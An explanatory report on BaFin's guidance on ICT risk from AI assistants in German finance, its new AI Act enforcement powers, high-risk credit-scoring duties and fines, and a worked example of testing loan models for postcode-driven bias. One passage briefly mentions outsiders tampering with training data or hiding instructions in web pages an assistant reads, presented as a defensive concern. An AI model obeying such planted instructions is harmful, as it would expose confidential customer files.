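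Suppose an employee asks the assistant to summarise a customer's loan file. If the assistant runs on the firm's own hardware, the file never leaves the building, but the firm's staff must find and repair every weakness in the system. If it runs in the firm's cloud tenant, the file is on rented machines in an area the firm controls, but the assistant stops working if the operator withdraws the model. If the model is outside the tenant, the file goes to the provider unless a filter blocks it or the assistant has no access to loan files.

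BaFin does not rank the set-ups or compare their costs. Using several models reduces dependence on any one operator, but it takes more work and does not help against a cloud failure if all the models run in the same cloud. For a model outside the tenant, BaFin suggests showing the conditions of use each time an employee opens the assistant. People soon stop reading such notices, so technical limits are likely to protect data better. BaFin adds that users must not be able to override a document's confidentiality level.

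The arrangement with an outside model is also the easiest to enter by accident, because standard office software may call such a model without the user's knowledge. The firm may then not have assessed the provider or added the system to its inventory, and employees cannot be careful about a transfer they don't know about.

Some risks arise in every set-up. The assistant may process data it has not been cleared to use, or show employees documents they have no right to see. Outsiders may tamper with its training data or the documents it consults, or hide instructions in web pages it reads. BaFin's main defence is to classify data by confidentiality and give the assistant and its users access only to what they need. It also suggests logging all requests, watching for unusual activity and having testers try to manipulate the assistant. A person should check answers on which security depends.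 Firms may also restrict the use of language models in systems that support critical or important functions.

PayTechLaw's *AI in the financial sector* concludes from the case study that a firm's risk depends on the operating model and data flows, not on what the firm uses the AI for. The case study cannot support a conclusion that strong, because BaFin varies the set-up but keeps the use the same. An assistant that drafts presentations and one that prepares loan decisions could have identical data flows, but the loan assistant would have to meet more requirements under DORA if lending is a critical or important function.

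### What the guidance leaves out

BaFin excludes from the guidance the autonomy and adaptability of AI systems, modelling methods and the data behind them, and the development and validation of models. The 2021 principles cover validation. The exclusion is not quite complete, since BaFin also recommends regular tests of an AI system's accuracy and reliability.

The exclusion applies to most aspects of data quality. According to BaFin, data quality usually covers whether data are complete, accurate, valid, consistent, representative and intact. DORA protects only the last of these, integrity. A lender's training data could be free of tampering, and so meet DORA's integrity requirement, but include so few self-employed borrowers that the resulting model misjudges them. BaFin calls good training data essential for AI, but DORA gives it no basis for requiring them.

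BaFin also says that hallucinations, in which a model states falsehoods convincingly, are not directly an ICT matter. The guidance therefore offers little help when an AI assistant invents a contract term and an employee sends it to a customer. The firm does have an ICT problem if the assistant shows an employee another customer's confidential file, though the invented term may do a customer more harm.

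The guidance discusses bias and explainability only in the case study. BaFin suggests avoiding bias by checking and cleaning data before use and teaching users to select data well. It proposes explanation tools mainly to help people examine an assistant's answers and detect manipulation. It sets no standard for bias or explainability, and this part of the paper doesn't help a customer who wants to know why a bank refused a loan.

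### Advice or expectation

BaFin states that the guidance defines no supervisory expectations and is not a binding interpretation of DORA. Advisers still tell their clients to take it seriously. The law firm Jones Day predicts in *BaFin's Expectations for ICT Risk Management and the Use of AI* that supervisors will treat it as a benchmark in practice. PayTechLaw accepts BaFin's disclaimer but thinks the paper shows how BaFin assesses AI risks, so firms can use its case study to justify their own choices to supervisors and auditors. The advisory firm Baker Tilly goes too far in *ICT risks when using AI* when it says the guidance marks the end of unregulated experimentation, because DORA had already applied to these systems for eleven months when the guidance appeared.

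Some commentators also make the advice sound stricter than it is. BaFin observes that firms "often" draw up an AI strategy and have their management approve it, whereas Jones Day lists such a strategy among the things firms have to ensure. BaFin says firms can, if necessary, add information on AI to the report on their yearly review of ICT risk, but PayTechLaw writes that they should. If clients follow these readings, an optional practice may become an industry norm that auditors could then expect of every firm.

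BaFin writes that firms "should" assess the risks before signing a contract with a cloud provider, although Article 28 of DORA makes this assessment compulsory. A firm therefore cannot tell from the word "should" whether a step is optional, and must check the article that BaFin cites.

The guidance is aimed mainly at larger banks and insurers and does not cover the simplified rules for ICT risk in Article 16 of DORA. IT Finanzmagazin's *BaFin beerdigt die BAIT* (2026) reports that BaFin will end its circular on banks' IT, known as BAIT, on 31 December 2026. From the next day, leasing and factoring companies, guarantee banks and some others must follow the simplified rules, so this gap will affect more firms. They will have to protect data even during processing, which BaFin describes as new and expects to take considerable effort. A BaFin notice from August 2025 helps them compare the old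 rules with the new, but they can apply the December guidance to their AI systems only by analogy.

BaFin calls the guidance a "living document" that it can adapt to new technology and rules. No revised version was known by early December 2026, although the threats had changed. In May, BaFin warned of "substantial" cyber risks from advances in AI and announced a new division for targeted inspections, according to Reuters' *Germany's finance watchdog to make targeted inspections amid 'substantial' AI risks* (2026). The warning followed the arrival of Mythos, a powerful model from the US company Anthropic. A June factsheet from Germany's banking association, Bankenverband (2026), explains that such models help attackers find and exploit weaknesses faster and with less skill, so banks must install many security updates in a short time. The guidance mainly concerns attacks on a firm's own AI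 systems, but attackers using these models can target any of its IT, including systems that contain no AI.

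## BaFin's powers under the EU AI Act since July 2026

BaFin's earlier papers explained existing duties or offered advice. On 29 July 2026, BaFin gained the power to enforce a law written for AI. The EU's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, bans some uses of AI, requires transparency about others and sets detailed duties for systems it classes as high-risk. Each member state had to name its enforcement authorities by 2 August 2025, according to the government bill published by the Bundestag, Germany's parliament. Germany did so almost a year late, in a law known as the KI-MIG.

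The KI-MIG makes BaFin a market surveillance authority, a term from product safety law for an authority that checks whether products on sale or in use comply with the rules. For BaFin, the products are AI systems, such as software that scores loan applicants.

### Firms and systems covered

BaFin is responsible for an AI system if a firm on a list of 25 kinds has marketed it, put it into service or used it, and the system is directly connected with a regulated financial activity. The list in the Bundesgesetzblatt's *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), the official text of the law, includes banks, insurers, fund managers, payment firms, pension funds and crypto-asset service providers. BaFin is also responsible for AI at the large banks that the European Central Bank supervises.

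Jens Obermöller, who heads BaFin's work on cyber risks and technology, explained the second condition in an interview on BaFin's website. He said BaFin would step in when firms use AI for activities that need BaFin's authorisation, according to Starling Insights' *BaFin Begins Monitoring Firms' Use of AI* (2026). BaFin therefore supervises a bank's loan software but not its recruitment software.

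The Bundesnetzagentur, the federal regulator of energy, telecoms and post, is responsible for recruitment software, as it is wherever the KI-MIG names no other authority. It also coordinates the other authorities and receives complaints from the public (Bundesnetzagentur, 2026). It passes complaints about financial AI to BaFin, and customers can also complain to BaFin directly.

Credit agencies, which sell scores to banks, are not on the list, so the Bundesnetzagentur appears to be responsible for an agency that markets a scoring system, and BaFin for the bank that uses it. Insurance and loan brokers licensed under trade law are also outside BaFin's remit. An AI office assistant that drafts presentations has no direct connection with lending, but it may have one when employees use it to assess loan files.

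In March 2026 the banking associations objected to this division as inefficient in a letter to parliament from their umbrella body, Deutsche Kreditwirtschaft (*Regierungsentwurf eines Gesetzes zur Durchführung der KI-Verordnung*, 2026). Banks manage risk under one firm-wide framework, whether a system scores borrowers or job applicants, and BaFin already knows these frameworks. The associations wanted BaFin to monitor every AI system in a bank and proposed deleting the words about a direct connection. In their view, the Bundesnetzagentur's coordinating role would keep standards comparable across industries.

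Parliament did not take up the proposal. The committee amendments in the Deutscher Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Digitales und Staatsmodernisierung* (2026) left the words in place, and they are in the final law. The associations had a fair point about duplicated work for banks, but the division benefits job applicants because the same authority checks recruitment software at a bank and at a car maker.

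### Investigations and fines

BaFin can demand documents and data, inspect business premises and order a firm to correct a system or stop using it. It can examine systems remotely, through a programming interface, and bring in outside technicians. Firms pay for inspections. Under the KI-MIG, an appeal against a BaFin order does not suspend it, so a bank may have to switch off a scoring system while it contests the order in court. The law has no such general rule for orders by the Bundesnetzagentur.

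The maximum fine given in press reports, €35 million or 7 per cent of annual turnover, applies only to prohibited practices. For most other breaches, Article 99 of the AI Act sets a maximum of €15 million or 3 per cent. The limit is the higher of the two figures, or the lower for small and medium-sized firms.

| Duty | Applies from | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid prohibited practices | 2 February 2025 | €35 million or 7% of turnover |
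| Promote employees' knowledge of AI | 2 February 2025 | None specified |
| Tell customers that they are dealing with a chatbot | 2 August 2026 | €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| Meet the requirements for high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 | €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| Assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights | 2 December 2027 | €50,000 |

The KI-MIG sets the last limit, €50,000, and also applies it to a firm that fails to explain a high-risk system's decision to the person affected. Article 86 of the AI Act entitles that person to a clear account of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The limit is a weak deterrent for a large bank, since refusing an explanation could cost less than building a system that can provide one. BaFin could still order the bank to comply.

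### Duties that already apply

The prohibited practice most relevant to finance is social scoring, which means rating people over time by their social behaviour or personal traits and treating them badly in an unrelated setting or more harshly than their behaviour justifies. Ordinary credit scoring, which uses financial data to judge whether someone will repay, is not social scoring. A lender that marked applicants down for their private friendships would be much closer to the ban. Reuters' *Germany's financial watchdog to monitor AI use at banks and insurers* (2026) reports that BaFin will look for firms that analyse sensitive information in ways that could unfairly disadvantage people.

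The chatbot rule requires that customers be told they are dealing with a machine, unless this is obvious. It does not require the chatbot's answers to be correct. The AI Act places the duty to inform customers on the provider, meaning whoever develops the system or has it developed, and puts it into service under its own name. A bank that offers a chatbot under its own brand may therefore be a provider even if a software company built the chatbot.

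### High-risk systems

The AI Act classes two uses of AI in finance as high-risk. One is evaluating the creditworthiness of natural persons or setting their credit scores, except to detect financial fraud. The other is risk assessment and pricing for natural persons in life and health insurance. Albers and colleagues write that these uses are classed as high-risk because such systems can affect people's livelihoods, for example by limiting their access to medical care.

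Several of BaFin's examples from 2021 fall outside these categories, including the motor insurer's driving discount, the sanctions check and the rating of companies. The loan software for small businesses in the 2018 study is a mixed case because some small businesses are limited companies, while others are run by natural persons, such as self-employed plumbers.

A provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, document it, keep logs and design it so that people can oversee it. The provider must use training data that is relevant and sufficiently representative, and examine it for bias that could lead to discrimination. These data requirements close the gap that DORA leaves on data quality. A firm that uses the system must assign competent people to oversee it and must monitor how it works.

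These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Less than a month before that date, the European Union's *Verordnung (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act and moved the date for the uses in finance to 2 December 2027. *Bafin to Supervise AI in the Financial Sector* (2026), a commentary by the IT security firm usd, gives the same date, citing BaFin.

Under Article 111 of the AI Act, a scoring system already in service when the duties begin is exempt until its design changes significantly. This again raises the question of when retraining turns a model into a different one, which BaFin and the Bundesbank left open in 2022. A bank that treats all retraining as maintenance could argue that its old system remains exempt for years.

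The definition of AI creates a second gap. The Bankenverband points to non-binding European Commission guidelines from February 2025, under which the regression methods that banks have long used in credit checks are not AI systems. If courts follow the guidelines, the high-risk duties will apply to banks that use neural networks for these checks but not to banks that use traditional regression, though both methods can put the same applicants at a disadvantage. That is hard to reconcile with BaFin's principle that the same business with the same risk should face the same rules.

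For systems that are covered, the AI Act accepts some existing financial rules as compliance:

- **Quality management:** A provider that follows the governance rules of EU financial law meets most of this duty. It must still set up the AI Act's own risk management, monitoring after launch and reporting of serious incidents.
- **Monitoring by users:** A bank or insurer that follows those governance rules also meets its duty to monitor a system it uses.
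- **Records:** Firms can keep technical documents and logs with the records that financial law already requires.

There is no such shortcut for data quality, human oversight or accuracy, the subjects on which BaFin's 2021 principles gave firms the most discretion.

### Monitoring and supervision

Obermöller described BaFin's new task as narrower than its usual one. "What the AI Act mandates is not supervision; it is monitoring," he said, as quoted by Retail Banker International. BaFin will examine a sample of widely used applications in particularly relevant areas rather than check every system. He expected fines to be rare if firms cooperate early.

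Sampling makes sense where many firms use similar systems, because a fault found at one bank may exist at others. It is less likely to catch a fault in a model that only one small lender has built and uses. For such models, BaFin depends more on complaints, but rejected loan applicants seldom know enough to make one.

The two tasks are also less separate in practice. BaFin keeps all its powers as a supervisor, and usd expects it to coordinate market surveillance closely with its regular supervision. If BaFin finds a biased credit model in a sample, it could therefore also question whether the bank has a proper business organisation.

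BaFin's president, Mark Branson, told Reuters that BaFin would ensure that access to financial services is fair and that AI discriminates against no one. According to usd, he also emphasised that people must be able to intervene in decisions and reverse them. However, a bank can reverse a refusal only if someone notices that it was wrong, and a pattern of discrimination may not be visible in any single file.

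BaFin also wants to allow experiments. A provider may test a high-risk system under real conditions if the authority approves its test plan. Under the KI-MIG, a plan counts as approved if the authority does not reply within 30 days. BaFin declined in 2020 to approve algorithms in advance, but it must now assess some test plans within that time.

### A test for discrimination

In a hypothetical example of what BaFin would have to look for, two groups of 1,000 people apply for the same loan, and 800 in each group would repay it. The bank's model is not given the applicants' group, but it uses their postcodes.

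| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Would repay | 800 | 800 |
| Approved and would repay | 680 | 480 |
| Approved and would not repay | 20 | 20 |
| Approval rate | 70% | 50% |
| Approval rate among those who would repay | 85% | 60% |
| Default rate among approved applicants | 2.9% | 4.0% |

The groups have the same risk, so risk cannot justify the gap of 20 percentage points. The model refuses 15 per cent of the people in group A who would repay, and 40 per cent of those in group B.

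The model never had the protected attribute, so removing it does not help. If the groups live in different areas, the postcode partly reveals group membership. An area may have a poor record because of earlier borrowers or because the bank has little data on it, and the model then applies that record to reliable applicants who live there now. Removing the postcode may not be enough, because an employer, a shop or a spending pattern can reveal similar information. Banks need data on group membership to test for this bias, so the AI Act allows the use of especially sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, to detect and correct it under strict conditions.

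Albers and colleagues describe a comparison of approval rates as the simplest test of fairness, but warn that it cannot identify discrimination against an individual. It can also wrongly suggest discrimination. For example, a model might approve 85 per cent of those who would repay and 10 per cent of those who would not, in both groups. If only 600 of the 1,000 people in group B would repay, the model approves 510 of them and 40 of the others. Group B's approval rate is then 55 per cent, against 70 per cent in group A, even though applicants who would repay have the same chance of approval in both groups.

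The better test therefore looks only at people who would repay, but the bank cannot identify all of them because it never learns whether rejected applicants would have repaid. In the original example, the bank knows that 480 people in group B repaid and 20 did not. Anywhere from none to all of the 500 it rejected could have been reliable, so its approval rate among reliable applicants in group B could be anywhere from 49 to 100 per cent. For group A, the range is 69 to 100 per cent. Because the ranges overlap, the bank cannot tell from its own records whether it treats the groups equally.

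Approved customers in group B default more often than those in group A, so a manager who looks only at the records of existing loans could wrongly conclude that the model is too generous to group B.

A bank could learn more by lending to a random sample of applicants whom the model rejects. If it approved 50 of the 500 rejected applicants in group B, about 32 would repay, which would suggest that roughly 320 of the 500 were reliable. But the other 18 would default, and German consumer law forbids a loan if the credit check leaves serious doubts about repayment. The experiment is therefore realistic mainly for applicants who narrowly miss the threshold. Data on loans that rejected applicants obtained elsewhere can also help, but those applicants are not a random sample.

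### The legal standard and enforcement so far

A proven gap is not necessarily illegal. Albers and colleagues distinguish direct discrimination, such as worse terms because of age, from indirect discrimination, in which a neutral rule puts a group at a disadvantage. For example, basing decisions on income disadvantages women but is lawful if there is an objective justification. They say BaFin can already act under the general rules on business organisation and promise "decisive action" against illegal discrimination, but they do not say how large a gap is acceptable.

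BaFin has added little detail since that article appeared in August 2024. Julia Wiens, its head of insurance supervision, said at an industry event in May 2026 that insurers must systematically address discrimination caused by unsuitable training data (Fiedler, 2026, *KI verlässt das Innovationslabor*). She did not propose a test for this risk.

German lawmakers have not settled the standard either. Lorch and Streitbörger (2026), in *Ein neues Gesetz für gestern*, criticise the draft reform of Germany's equal treatment act for leaving out discrimination by algorithms. A separate draft from early 2026 would have dealt with the postcode example more directly by banning address data from credit scores. Bitkom (2026), the association of Germany's digital industry, opposed the ban because fraudsters use certain addresses, such as large housing blocks, unusually often. That is a stronger reason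 to allow addresses in fraud checks than to let them lower an honest applicant's credit score.

BaFin had issued no publicly known fine or order under the AI Act by early December 2026. It had held its powers for only four months, and the duties most relevant to discrimination did not yet apply. In the meantime, a rejected applicant may get more help from data protection law, which restricts decisions made solely by automated means. Dr. Datenschutz's *KI-Aufsicht für Unternehmen* argues that data protection authorities usually matter more than the Bundesnetzagentur to companies that use AI.

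The KI-MIG requires the federal government to evaluate the new structure within 18 months, by the end of January 2028. By then, the high-risk duties will have applied for less than two months, so the first evaluation can show little about how well BaFin enforces them. A second evaluation is due by July 2029.
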